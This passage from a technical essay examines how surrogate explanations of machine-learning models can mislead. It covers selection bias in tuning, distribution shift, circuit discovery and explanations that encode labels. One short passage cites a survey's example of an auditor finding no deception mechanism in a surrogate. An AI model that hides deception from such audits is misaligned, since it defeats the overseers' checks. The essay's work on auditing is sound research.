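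In this example, all ten surrogates are equally good, so the choice does no harm and only the reported score is wrong. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) distinguishes meta-overfitting from overtuning. Meta-overfitting is the difference between the winner's validation score and its true performance. Overtuning occurs when the search replaces a candidate with one that scores better on the validation data but is actually worse. Overtuning requires meta-overfitting, but meta-overfitting often occurs alone, because scores that are all too high by the same amount stay in the same order.

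Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the records of several large tuning studies of ordinary predictive models, not surrogates. Among runs where tuning had improved test performance at some point, about 60% had no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first or default setting. Small datasets made overtuning more likely, and repeated cross-validation made it less likely. (Cross-validation splits the data into several parts and uses each in turn for validation.) In several of the studies, tuning on the share of correct labels was riskier than tuning on a score that uses the probabilities. The same may well be true of fidelity measured by label match, which also ignores the probabilities.

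#### Why the bias is usually smaller

The figure of 0.933 assumes that the ten surrogates' errors are independent, which is unrealistic. They all imitate the same model, and the builder scores them on the same 200 inputs. If the validation set happens to contain many hard inputs, all ten scores go down together, and that doesn't help any one of them to win. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $r$, the expected best score becomes

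$$0.90+1.54\times0.0212\times\sqrt{1-r}$$

With a correlation of 0.75, this falls to 0.916, which halves the bias. Two surrogates with 90% fidelity have this correlation if one matches the model and the other doesn't on 4.5% of inputs. Neighbouring values of K could easily produce surrogates that similar.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured the similarity of 66 image classifiers that researchers had tested on the same benchmark, ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. If all the classifiers were equally accurate, that much similarity would cut the selection bias by a little over a third. Mania and colleagues also proved a bound that accounts for similarity, and they calculated that it allows about four times as many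 models to share a test set as the standard bound does, for the same guarantee. Their evidence concerns accuracy, but the argument also applies to fidelity, because a surrogate either matches its model or doesn't on each input.

#### Comparing two surrogates

Shared inputs also make it easier to compare surrogates. Mania and colleagues mention this advantage, which they credit to Yadav and Bottou. Suppose that surrogate A has eight concepts and matches the model on 184 of 200 inputs, while surrogate B has four concepts and matches it on 180. The inputs divide like this:

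| | B matches | B doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| A matches | 177 | 7 |
| A doesn't match | 3 | 13 |

The 190 inputs on which A and B both succeed or both fail don't help to decide between them, so only the other ten count. If A and B had the same true fidelity, each of those ten would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split of seven to three or wider, in either direction, would come up about 34% of the time. These results therefore give no good reason to add four more concepts. A split of nine to one would be stronger evidence, because it would come up only about 2% of the time.

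Pairing also gives a more precise estimate of the difference. A leads by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.016. If the builder treated the two scores as coming from separate samples, the standard error would be 0.029. The coin-toss calculation is only right for a pair that the builder chose before seeing the scores, since the winner of a large search is likely to have a lopsided split against some rival just because it won.

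#### Getting an honest score

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that these problems can be serious for ordinary classifiers. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier's settings on each one by cross-validation. The cross-validation error kept falling as tuning continued, but the true error began to rise after the first 30 to 40 steps.

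One study compared, on 13 standard datasets, a classifier with one width setting for all its input features and a version with a separate width for each feature. The second version had a significantly higher test error on most of the datasets, even though it can copy the first by making all its widths equal and so could never do worse with ideal tuning. On heart disease data with 13 features, the extra settings improved the tuning score from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%. Someone who tunes K, tree depth, the network layer and several penalties on one small validation set also risks improving the validation score while increasing the error on new data.

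Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias in the reported error when researchers tune the settings on all the data and then cross-validate with those settings fixed. The reported error was too low on all 13 datasets, although there were only two settings to tune. The bias was 1.19 percentage points on breast cancer data and 0.02 on an easy artificial problem. Differences between good classifiers are often no bigger than this bias.

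Their remedy is to treat the search as part of the fitting and repeat it for every split of the data. For a surrogate, this nested validation would work as follows:

1. Divide the inputs into five parts and set one aside.
2. Run the whole search on the other four parts, including the discovery of the concepts, using cross-validation within those parts to choose K.
3. Measure the winner's fidelity on the part set aside.
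4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside in turn, and average the five results.

The average describes the search procedure rather than a single surrogate, because the five rounds may choose different values of K. To get the surrogate that readers will see, the builder runs the search once more on all the data. The nested version takes more computation than plain cross-validation. With four values of K and five inner parts, it fits 105 surrogates instead of 20.

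Nested cross-validation isn't always worth the extra computation. In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) compared it with plain cross-validation for choosing among 12 kinds of classifier on 115 real datasets. Plain cross-validation usually led to a classifier that was just as good for practical purposes, as long as there were few settings to tune, but it still overestimated how well the chosen classifier performed. Someone building a surrogate can therefore often skip the nesting when choosing K, but needs data that had no part in that choice if they also want to publish the surrogate's fidelity.

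Selection bias is easier to avoid with a surrogate than with most predictive models, because the original model can label new inputs. If the builder can still run that model and has unused inputs, they can choose K, freeze the surrogate and score it on a newly labeled batch. With 2,000 new inputs, a fidelity of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.007 and no selection bias. Burger used separate inputs for fitting and scoring, generating 3,000 to fit each local surrogate and another 4,500 to score it. If the builder changes K after seeing the score, the batch no longer gives an unbiased estimate. The batch also has to contain the kind of inputs that the fidelity claim covers, because fresh inputs of the same kind as the old ones can't reveal a failure on other kinds.

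#### Tuning on the input being explained

*BELLATREX* chooses among 27 combinations of settings separately for each patient's prediction, picking the one that brings the surrogate's output closest to the forest's. This selection does not bias the measured fidelity, because the forest's output for that patient is known and the gap between the two outputs can be calculated exactly. The method can also run the same search for every future patient, since the forest's output will be available then too. The average fidelity over test patients is therefore an unbiased estimate of how closely the method will match the forest's outputs.

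The score is much weaker evidence that the rules explain the output. Suppose each of the 27 combinations missed the forest's prediction by an independent random amount between 0 and 0.10. The smallest miss would average 0.10/28, or less than 0.004, so the best combination would average a fidelity above 0.996 even though every match was a coincidence. The effect is smaller for real combinations because they overlap a great deal, but the search still favors coincidental matches.

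To test whether the surrogate matches more than a single output of the forest, the builder can freeze the chosen rules and weights, change the patient's record slightly in ways that still satisfy the rules' conditions, and compare the surrogate's prediction with the forest's new output. A useful baseline is a combination chosen at random from the 27. If the tuned surrogate beats the random one on the original record but not on the altered ones, the tuning has only fitted a single number. A good average fit over a neighbourhood can also hide errors close to the point, so it makes sense to report a local explanation's fit both at the point and around it.

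### Copying the model's mistakes

A surrogate can score as well on test data as on training data, and have an unbiased test score, but still be wrong about the world because it copies the model's mistakes. This can be tested by counting how often the surrogate gives the same wrong answer on inputs the model gets wrong. In the earlier example of ten emails, the surrogate copied both of the spam filter's mistakes.

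A surrogate meant to explain a model should copy the model's mistakes. An auditor who wants to know why a spam filter blocks legitimate messages, for example, needs a surrogate that blocks them too. The same surrogate would mislead someone who wants to learn what makes an email spam, but calling it over-fitted confuses the two purposes. Adding validation data won't make it less misleading, since a perfectly faithful surrogate would copy every mistake.

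GLGExplainer succeeded in this way on the artificial graphs, where its formula copied the network's mistake of putting graphs with all three shapes in the class meant for graphs with exactly two. The formula was also right about the graphs with two shapes, since the network classified at least 98% of them correctly. The formula agreed more closely with the network than with the true labels (0.96 against 0.92 on the training graphs), as one would expect if it was following the network.

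This success is limited in two ways. Graphs with all three shapes were rare and never occurred in the test set, so test fidelity would have been the same whether or not the formula captured the network's error on them. The network also misclassified 15% of the graphs that had only a grid, and the formula misses this error. It differs from the true rule only on graphs with all three shapes, so it classifies every grid-only graph correctly. A formula that refers only to which shapes are present can't separate the grid-only graphs that the network gets wrong from the ones it gets right.

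Eshbaugh looks at the case where readers want to learn about the world. The paper's linearity score is the fidelity of the best linear surrogate, measured by R². As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy samples of the wavy curve $x\sin x$. The network fitted the curve with an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01. A linear model trained on the data did equally badly.

On the medical insurance data described earlier, R² against the true costs fell from 0.87 for the network to 0.67 for its linear surrogate, below the 0.78 of a linear model trained on the costs themselves. Eshbaugh's explanation is that the surrogate lost the nonlinear part of the network, which contained its advantage. That can explain a drop from 0.87 to 0.78, since a linear model can't do better than the best linear fit. It can't explain the further drop to 0.67. If $g_f$ is the best linear fit to the network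 and $g_y$ is the best linear fit to the true costs *y*, then on the same inputs

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-g_f)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(y-g_y)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[(g_f-g_y)^2\big]$$

The last term is the part of the network's error that follows a linear trend. It would have to be 0.11 of the variance in costs (0.78 minus 0.67), out of a total error of 0.13. Subtracting a linear trend from the network's predictions would then raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems implausibly high for insurance costs. More likely, the linear models were not the best fits on the inputs used for scoring, perhaps because there were too few inputs, so the size of the shortfall is doubtful. The abstract mentions several cases in which a surrogate did worse than a linear model trained on the data, but the reported results include only one, the insurance data.

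In Eshbaugh's third dataset, on California house prices, accuracy changed while fidelity stayed about the same. The network and its surrogate learned from districts in the middle 80% by income. In those districts the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's. In the richest tenth it was 0.086 smaller, and fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups. The network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93 in the rich districts, and the surrogate, a straight line, happened to do less badly there. Fidelity of 0.65 isn't high, so this is weak evidence about surrogates that imitate a network closely.

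A builder who wants to learn about the world should therefore train the same kind of simple model on the true labels and compare its accuracy with the surrogate's. If the directly trained model is at least as accurate, the builder has no reason to learn about insurance costs or house prices from an imitation of a network. The comparison is irrelevant to someone auditing the network, who may even want a more complex surrogate than fidelity seems to justify. The only part of GLGExplainer's formula that revealed the network's error covered graphs with all three shapes. These graphs were so rare that deleting that part would probably have lowered fidelity by a few points at most, so a builder who wanted a shorter explanation could have deleted it.

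## Agreement on validation data and disagreement elsewhere

Like GLGExplainer's test score, which left out graphs with all three shapes, every fidelity score depends on which inputs it covers. It is an average over some source of inputs, and inputs that never come from that source have no influence on it. If μ is the distribution of the inputs, fidelity is

$$F_\mu(g)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\big[s(f(x),g(x))\big]$$

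where *s* scores the agreement on one input, for example 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. More held-out data from the same source only make the estimate of this average more precise.

If the inputs fall into separate regions $A_1,\dots,A_R$, the score is a weighted average of the fidelity in each:

$$F_\mu(g)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mu(A_r)\,F_r(g)$$

The weights can determine which K wins. Suppose a model predicts which emergency patients need a hospital bed, and a builder compares surrogates with four and eight concepts. These invented figures show their fidelity for adults and children, and overall fidelity for two mixes of patients:

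| Concepts | Adults | Children | 10% children | 50% children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.894 | 0.870 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.916 | 0.820 |

Eight concepts match the model better than four if a tenth of the validation patients are children, but worse if half are, and the order switches at about 22%. This could happen if the four extra concepts mostly distinguish between kinds of adult patient, and fitting them to adults distorts the predictions for children. If the validation set contained only adults, eight concepts would match better however many adults the builder added.

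The linear surrogate for Eshbaugh's house-price network shows a similar drop. Its R² against the network was about 0.65 in middle-income and rich districts but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth, which the training data also left out. The network's typical error was nearly the same in the poorest tenth (0.55) as in the middle districts (0.52), so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the drop. Some of the drop may come from the measure, because gaps of the same size between surrogate and network give a lower R² if the network predicts similar prices for most poor districts. Reporting the average gap as well would show whether it does.

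### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer contains attention heads, which control how much information each position in a text takes from earlier positions. For the current position, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier position.

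They simplified the keys and queries in two ways, both using 1,000 training sequences. One kept only the few directions in which the lists varied most, and the other used K-means to replace each list with the nearest cluster centre. A third simplification needed no data because it only made the head take all its information from the highest-scoring position. The rest of the network stayed the same, so these simplified models aren't surrogates trained on outputs. But the number of directions or clusters has the same role as K does for a surrogate, and a builder could also choose it by agreement with the original.

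The first models they simplified had two layers and learned to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The original models made no errors on bracket patterns from training, even when the bracket types were different. They were nearly perfect on new patterns and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. A simplified model that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on the familiar patterns, but often disagreed with it on new ones.

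But the familiar patterns were an unusually easy test. They contained at most 30 symbols, because long strings hardly ever repeat a pattern. When Friedman and colleagues drew new strings at random from the training source, nearly all had new patterns, and the results were about the same as on the long strings with new patterns. Ordinary validation data would therefore have revealed this gap.

A simplified model with eight dimensions failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. Validation data from the training source would not have revealed this gap, because nesting that deep never occurs there. The directions with the most variation encode information such as whether the depth is odd or even. The original seems to need finer information about depth as well, and the simplification discards some of it.

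In most of these tests, the simplified model generalised worse than the original, so someone who relied on it would underestimate how well the original handles new inputs. The simplification that needed no data matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate and so would lead someone to overestimate the original.

The second set of models had four layers and predicted the next character in Java code. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time, agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go (p ≤ 0.005). The gap was largest for a head that seems to help copy names from earlier in the code. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, so unfamiliar inputs don't always lower agreement. All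 the models were small, and simplifying several heads at once might have larger effects.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, showed that models can agree on validation data and behave very differently on other inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. It contained no strings that would separate the rules, such as ")(". All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on held-out data. On strings that did separate the rules, one group of models counted brackets, another checked the nesting, and a few looked only at the first bracket. A surrogate that counts brackets would therefore have at least 99% fidelity to all 270 models on held-out data, but very low fidelity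 to the nesting models on strings that separate the rules.

Models with an attention head that tracked nesting errors on ordinary strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. But disabling the attention patterns of some of those heads improved accuracy, which means those heads worked against the rule. Disabling the patterns reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

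New inputs also cause problems for sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove that the most active directions can't rotate far if the activations' average squares and products change little. This guarantees that small shifts are safe but doesn't prove that large ones are harmful. They also realigned existing dictionaries using about 2,000 unlabeled activations from the new inputs. In one test, on prompts meant to provoke false statements, they replaced some of GPT-2's activations with reconstructions from a related kind of dictionary. This changed the model's prediction loss by 0.047 with the old dictionary and 0.001 with the realigned one. Realignment keeps each feature active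 on the same inputs but changes its direction, so a builder should check that the old feature descriptions still fit.

### Errors near the explained point

Burger's local surrogates, as described earlier, fitted worse near the explained points than over the whole neighbourhood. Burger also scored them by target-model skill, which replaces the average in R² with a reference predictor *r*:

$$\text{TMS}_\mu(g;r)=1-\frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}$$

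$D_\mu$ is the mean squared gap from the original model over the distribution μ. The reference here always gave the network's average probability on the inputs used for fitting. The results by distance from the explained point were:

| Distance | Share of inputs | Mean squared gap | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
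| All inputs | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall skill of 0.74 mainly describes inputs far from the point. At the points themselves, where the network's probability was close to 0.5, the surrogates were off by 0.19 on average. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its labels made almost no difference. The contrast is probably smaller for most other points, because Burger chose points on the boundary between the classes, where a network's output tends to change fastest.

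Burger's second experiment tested whether generated inputs were realistic. Adding noise to each feature separately can break the correlations between features. For two almost perfectly correlated measurements of tumour size, 66% of the generated pairs were unusual by the standards of real data, compared with 12% when the noise preserved the correlation. But preserving correlations didn't prevent the impossible census records mentioned earlier. Most people have no capital gains or losses, so symmetrical noise makes each of these features negative half the time. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible values.

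The third experiment varied how LIME, a widely used program for local linear surrogates, sampled inputs to explain a random forest. Shuffling feature values among the sampled records changed which feature had the largest weight in 16% to 20% of 250 explanations, while drawing a new sample changed it in 8%. The mean squared gap between surrogate and forest on real held-out neighbours was between 0.0064 and 0.0066 in all these cases, so a builder couldn't use fidelity to choose between the explanations. LIME's own sampling method had a larger gap, 0.017, and changed the top feature in 90% of cases. Fidelity on real records is evidence against that method, but the experiment doesn't show which part of it was responsible.

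### Coverage

*Understanding surrogate explanations* uses the term coverage for the size of the region in which a surrogate should match the model, measured by the radius of a sphere around the explained input. In one experiment, a neural network separated two interlocking half-moons of points, and a linear classifier imitated it within spheres of different sizes. Fidelity generally fell as the radius grew. One of the classifier's two weights was negative in small spheres but positive in the largest, so enlarging the sphere reversed the direction of that feature's effect in the explanation of the same prediction.

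A simple curve shows why a wider region needs either a more complex surrogate or a lower score. Suppose the original model computes $f(x)=x^2$ and the surrogate consists of K straight pieces of equal width. Over an interval of width *w*, the smallest possible worst-case error is

$$\frac{w^2}{8K^2}$$

With one piece, the error is 0.125 at a width of 1 and 0.5 at a width of 2. Adding a second piece at the larger width brings the error back to 0.125. On the same kind of curve, a builder who doubles the width can therefore double the number of pieces to keep the error the same, or keep one piece and accept four times the error.

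The study found this pattern with decision trees too. When tree size was unlimited, smaller regions produced simpler trees. A builder could shrink the region until one rule matches the model perfectly, but *Understanding surrogate explanations* points out that such an explanation would be of little use. It recommends looking at a range of radii instead of fixing one in advance.

However, average fidelity doesn't always fall as the region grows. Burger's surrogates scored better over the whole neighbourhood than near the point, probably because the network's probabilities are close to 0 or 1 far from the boundary and so easier to match. A surrogate that must also fit a wider region can't match the original region better than the best one fitted to that region alone. But if the added inputs are easy to match, they can raise the average enough to hide worse fidelity in the original region. A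 builder comparing regions of different sizes should therefore also score all the surrogates on the inputs the regions share.

### Matching behaviour and matching mechanism

Agreement on a wider range of inputs also gives better evidence about how a model works, because it rules out more alternatives. But even agreement on every possible input would not rule out all of them. For example, two programs can always agree on whether round brackets are properly nested but work differently. One keeps a running count of the open brackets, while the other repeatedly deletes adjacent pairs, "()", and checks whether anything remains.

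Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy fidelity problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. A surrogate may match the original model's outputs but add steps or leave some out. In their example, an auditor searches a surrogate for a mechanism of deception and finds none. This result is only weak evidence that the original model is safe.

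Two models can also agree on answers while relying on different parts of the input. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied when one model can stand in for another, using full language models rather than simple surrogates as the stand-ins. They compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short passages and measured how well one model's preference for "yes" predicted another's. They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how well the resulting change in one model's preference predicted the change in another's. The median r² over all pairs of models was 0.72 for the preferences but only 0.45 for the changes.

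Some of the agreement on preferences came from both models answering correctly. For one pair, r² was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 on questions with the answer "true" and 0.35 on those with the answer "false". Among questions that both models answered correctly, the changes could agree better than the preferences. The gap between 0.72 and 0.45 is therefore not a pure measure of how much the models' reasons differ.

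High fidelity can also come from combining two mechanisms in one explanation. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that reproduce one of its behaviours. They searched for a single circuit using a mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 means the full model's performance, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits they found for each task separately scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. Most of the mixed circuit's connections belonged to one separate circuit or the other, but not both, so it combined two mechanisms, although you could not tell this from its scores.

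The same thing may happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues compared the circuits for 136 pairs of task variants, such as questions about the first or the eighth object in a list. Both circuits worked on both variants in only 43 pairs. One circuit scored 0.93 on questions about the first object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for them before looking for circuits, which would give each group its own explanation.

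Barez and colleagues recommend a stricter test of mechanism, the interchange intervention. The builder copies an internal value from the model's run on one input into its run on another, makes the corresponding change in the surrogate, and checks whether both outputs change in the same way. This tests whether the matched parts have the same role. However, someone has to decide which parts correspond, and a flexible enough mapping can make almost any surrogate pass.

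Interventions can also put a network into conditions that never occur in normal use. To score a circuit, researchers usually replace the signals from the rest of the network with zeros, averages or signals from another prompt. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size from four search methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better validation score did worse on new prompts. Some of these reversals may have occurred because the measures differed, since the validation score used whole probability distributions and the test used answers.

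The replacement signals also matter. On a year-comparison task, the validation score misranked 4% of pairs of deliberately altered circuits when the replacements came from other prompts and 53% when they were zeros. In a separate test, restoring some of the network's normal signals corrected 96 of 100 selected misrankings. A builder who chooses an explanation by an intervention score therefore needs to consider the conditions inside the network as well as the inputs.

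### Validating where readers will use the explanation

The builder should choose K using inputs like those readers will use the explanation for. In the hospital example, that means collecting records from the new hospital and running the original model on them. If the builder can't get enough new records but knows the hospital's mix of patients, they can estimate fidelity for each group in the validation set and weight each estimate by the group's share of the hospital's patients. This works only if the children in the validation set resemble those at the new hospital.

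Reporting fidelity by region lets readers apply their own weights. The builder should define the regions before seeing the scores and report the number of inputs in each, because small groups produce noisy results. With 40 children and a true fidelity of 0.90, the standard error is 0.047, more than twice as large as with 200. The builder can sample more children than their share of patients and then correct the weights when computing the overall score. For a local explanation, one of the regions should be the area immediately around the explained point.

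If nobody knows the future mix of patients, one option is to choose the K with the highest fidelity in its worst region. In the example, that is four concepts, with a minimum fidelity of 0.84, compared with 0.70 for eight. But one small or unusually difficult group can then determine the explanation for everyone. Another option is to keep eight concepts and offer the explanation only for adults, which covers fewer patients but avoids presenting a fidelity of 0.70 as though it were 0.92.

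For inputs that nobody can collect yet, builders can make test sets that change one thing at a time, as Friedman and colleagues did with more deeply nested brackets and new programming languages. Builders should also list the kinds of input they didn't test. Once the explanation is in use, they can keep measuring fidelity in each region on new inputs and refit the surrogate if fidelity falls.

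## Explanations that match the model and say little

Even a surrogate that matches the model in every region can leave its readers no wiser. An explanation is uninformative if it gives a reader who already has the model's output no help in predicting other outputs or in working out which properties of the input matter. To make this exact, fix a list Q of questions about the model, such as "Would it still approve this loan if the applicant earned 5,000 less?" The reader's gain is

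$$G_Q(e)=A_Q\big(x,\hat f(x),e\big)-A_Q\big(x,\hat f(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\hat f(x)$ is the model's output, $e$ is the explanation, and $A_Q$ is the share of the questions that the reader answers correctly in the time available. If the gain is zero, the explanation is uninformative for that reader and those questions. If it is negative, the explanation is misleading. For a global surrogate, the reader starts from a sample of inputs and outputs instead of a single pair.

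The time limit matters because a printout of a network's weights determines every output of the network, but nobody can work out even one output by hand in an afternoon. It also matters who the reader is, because a chemist and a lawyer will learn different amounts from the same molecular fragment.

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, propose a weaker condition that can be checked without any readers. An explanation should give some information about the classifier beyond the predicted label. At a minimum, two different classifiers should get different explanations for at least one input that they label the same way. Suppose one bank's model uses only income, another's uses only debt, and both approve the same applicant. The explanation "income is above 40,000" helps tell the models apart, but "the applicant belongs to the approved group"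 doesn't, because it is true of both.

### Restating the output

Suppose a network labels photographs as cats, dogs or horses, and someone builds a surrogate by running K-means on its last-layer activations with K = 3. The network computes its label from these activations with one weighted sum per class, so training pushes apart the activations of photographs with different labels. K-means will then often find one cluster per label. The surrogate has three rules, such as "if the photograph is in cluster 1, the output is cat", and might match the network on 99% of held-out photographs. But "cluster 1" is only another name for the photographs that the network labels "cat". Example photographs from each cluster add little, since sorting photographs by the network's label would produce much the same three groups.

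The amount that a cluster number Z can add to the output $\hat Y$ has a ceiling, the conditional entropy:

$$H(Z\mid\hat Y)=-\sum_{c}p(c)\sum_{k}p(k\mid c)\log_2 p(k\mid c)$$

A bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With three clusters, if 99% of each class falls in its own cluster and 0.5% in each of the others, the ceiling on what the clusters add to the class label is 0.09 bits. With six clusters that split each class evenly in two, the ceiling is at least 1 bit, which is enough to separate, for example, cats indoors from cats outdoors. Fidelity could be 99% in both cases, and a grid search that breaks ties in favour of fewer clusters would then keep three. The ceiling only shows what is possible, because a meaningless split of each class by coin toss would also add 1 bit.

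Held-out data can't expose the problem because the builder assigns each new photograph to a cluster by running the network up to its last layer, one step before the answer. The surrogate therefore starts from activations that nearly determine the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong. If the network misclassifies a blurred horse as a dog, the photograph's activations will probably fall in the dog cluster, and the surrogate will again match the network's answer. More varied photographs, which exposed the failures in the previous section, may not help here either. A reader who wants to predict the network's output on a new photograph still has to run the network.

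An explanation with as many concepts as classes can still be informative. GLGExplainer's two prototypes for the mutagenicity network also come close to dividing the molecules by predicted class, but one of them stands for a nitro group, which a chemist can look for in a molecule that the network has never processed.

### Answers hidden in the choice of inputs

An explanation can also convey the answer while appearing to point at evidence. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies explainers made of two networks trained together. The selector receives the whole input and picks a few features, and the predictor predicts the label from those features alone. Jethani and colleagues trained the networks on true labels, but the same method explains a model if the model's outputs replace those labels.

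However, the selector can itself predict the label and encode it in its choice of feature. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so the position of a single pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits, while naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Selecting the top-left pixel could mean "seven", for example. Jethani and colleagues proved that such a code, which selects at most one feature per input, is the best solution when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises every selected feature.

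One of these explainers, L2X, behaved this way in practice. Given one pixel per image, its predictor correctly classified 96.0% of 10,000 test digits, compared with 97.8% for a model given every pixel. Jethani and colleagues chose the one-pixel setting by trying 1, 5, 15, 50, 100 and 200 pixels and keeping the smallest number whose accuracy was within 5% of the full model's. A rule that prefers short explanations can therefore select one that encodes the answer.

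To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images from which they had removed each pixel with a probability of one half. Because the removal was random, the evaluator could learn about the digit only from the pixel values, not from which pixels remained. Given L2X's single pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits. That figure may be slightly unfair, because the evaluator's training images had roughly 390 visible pixels and never just one. They did find that EVAL-X performed about as well as separate models trained for each subset of features, but that comparison is feasible only when there are few features. Their own explainer, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random subsets to prevent a private code. Its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% when measured with EVAL-X.

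On chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy at spotting an enlarged heart fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, which is close to guessing because about half of the images showed the condition. Two radiologists ranked the explanations for 50 of these X-rays without a fixed order of presentation. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of four, and L2X came last with 3.57.

#### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a definition. An explanation of this kind has two parts, the selection (which inputs it shows) and the values of those inputs. It encodes if, once the reader has the values, the selection still gives information about the label:

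$$y\not\perp E_v\mid x_v=a$$

Here $x_v=a$ means that the inputs in subset $v$ have the values $a$, and $E_v$ is 1 if the explainer selected exactly that subset and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of", and the condition must hold for some explanations that actually occur. In the paper's example, an explainer shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither fact is related to pneumonia, but the reader can infer the diagnosis from which one is shown.

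Encoding can be less blatant. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are fair coin tosses, coded as 0 or 1. The label copies *a* if *c* is 1 and *b* if *c* is 0, except that it takes the opposite value 10% of the time. An explainer that always shows the coin being copied looks sensible, but it leaves out *c*, which decides which coin to copy. Two existing tests, ROAR and FRESH, give this explainer their best possible score. Both check whether the inputs left out of the explanation can still predict the label. Here those inputs can't, because *c* is useless without the coin it selects.

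Puli and colleagues propose a score called STRIPE-X. It starts from the EVAL-X score, the average log-probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label, and subtracts a penalty for encoding. The penalty is the information that the selection gives about the label beyond the shown values, multiplied by a weight, which they set at 20. In the coin example, perfect estimates of both parts would give these scores (in natural logarithms, where higher is better):

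| Explanation shows | EVAL-X | Penalty | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the copied coin | −0.441 | 2.035 | −2.476 |
| Always *a* | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| *c* and the copied coin | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |

EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation highest, and Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if the builder limits the explanation to one coin, EVAL-X gives a higher score to the explainer that leaves out *c*. Builders often impose such limits to keep explanations readable. Puli and colleagues restricted REAL-X to one quarter of each image in a task with the same structure. Its explanations left out the deciding feature throughout the dataset, although its design rules out a private code between selector and predictor.

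*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that an encoded explanation can easily pass EVAL-X. Each explanation consisted of words from a film review that are statistically typical of the label the model had predicted. Choosing these words requires the predicted label but no information about how the model used them. The explanations scored above the cutoff for detecting encoding at every length from 10 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

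Language models also encode when they explain themselves. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another. Some ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 gave the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. These explanations identify a relevant word, but they wouldn't tell a reader what happens to the output if the last sentence changes. STRIPE-X flagged them with a score of −2.78, well below the −0.69 that an explanation with no information about the label would get. Its scores depend on how well the builder can train the models that estimate its two parts, and on the weight.

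### Copying the model

A surrogate can avoid hidden codes, match the model exactly, and still fail because it is as hard to read as the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that perfect fidelity would defeat the purpose of an explanation. With its unstated premise filled in, the argument runs:

1. An explanation is a separate model that should reproduce most of the original model's behaviour.
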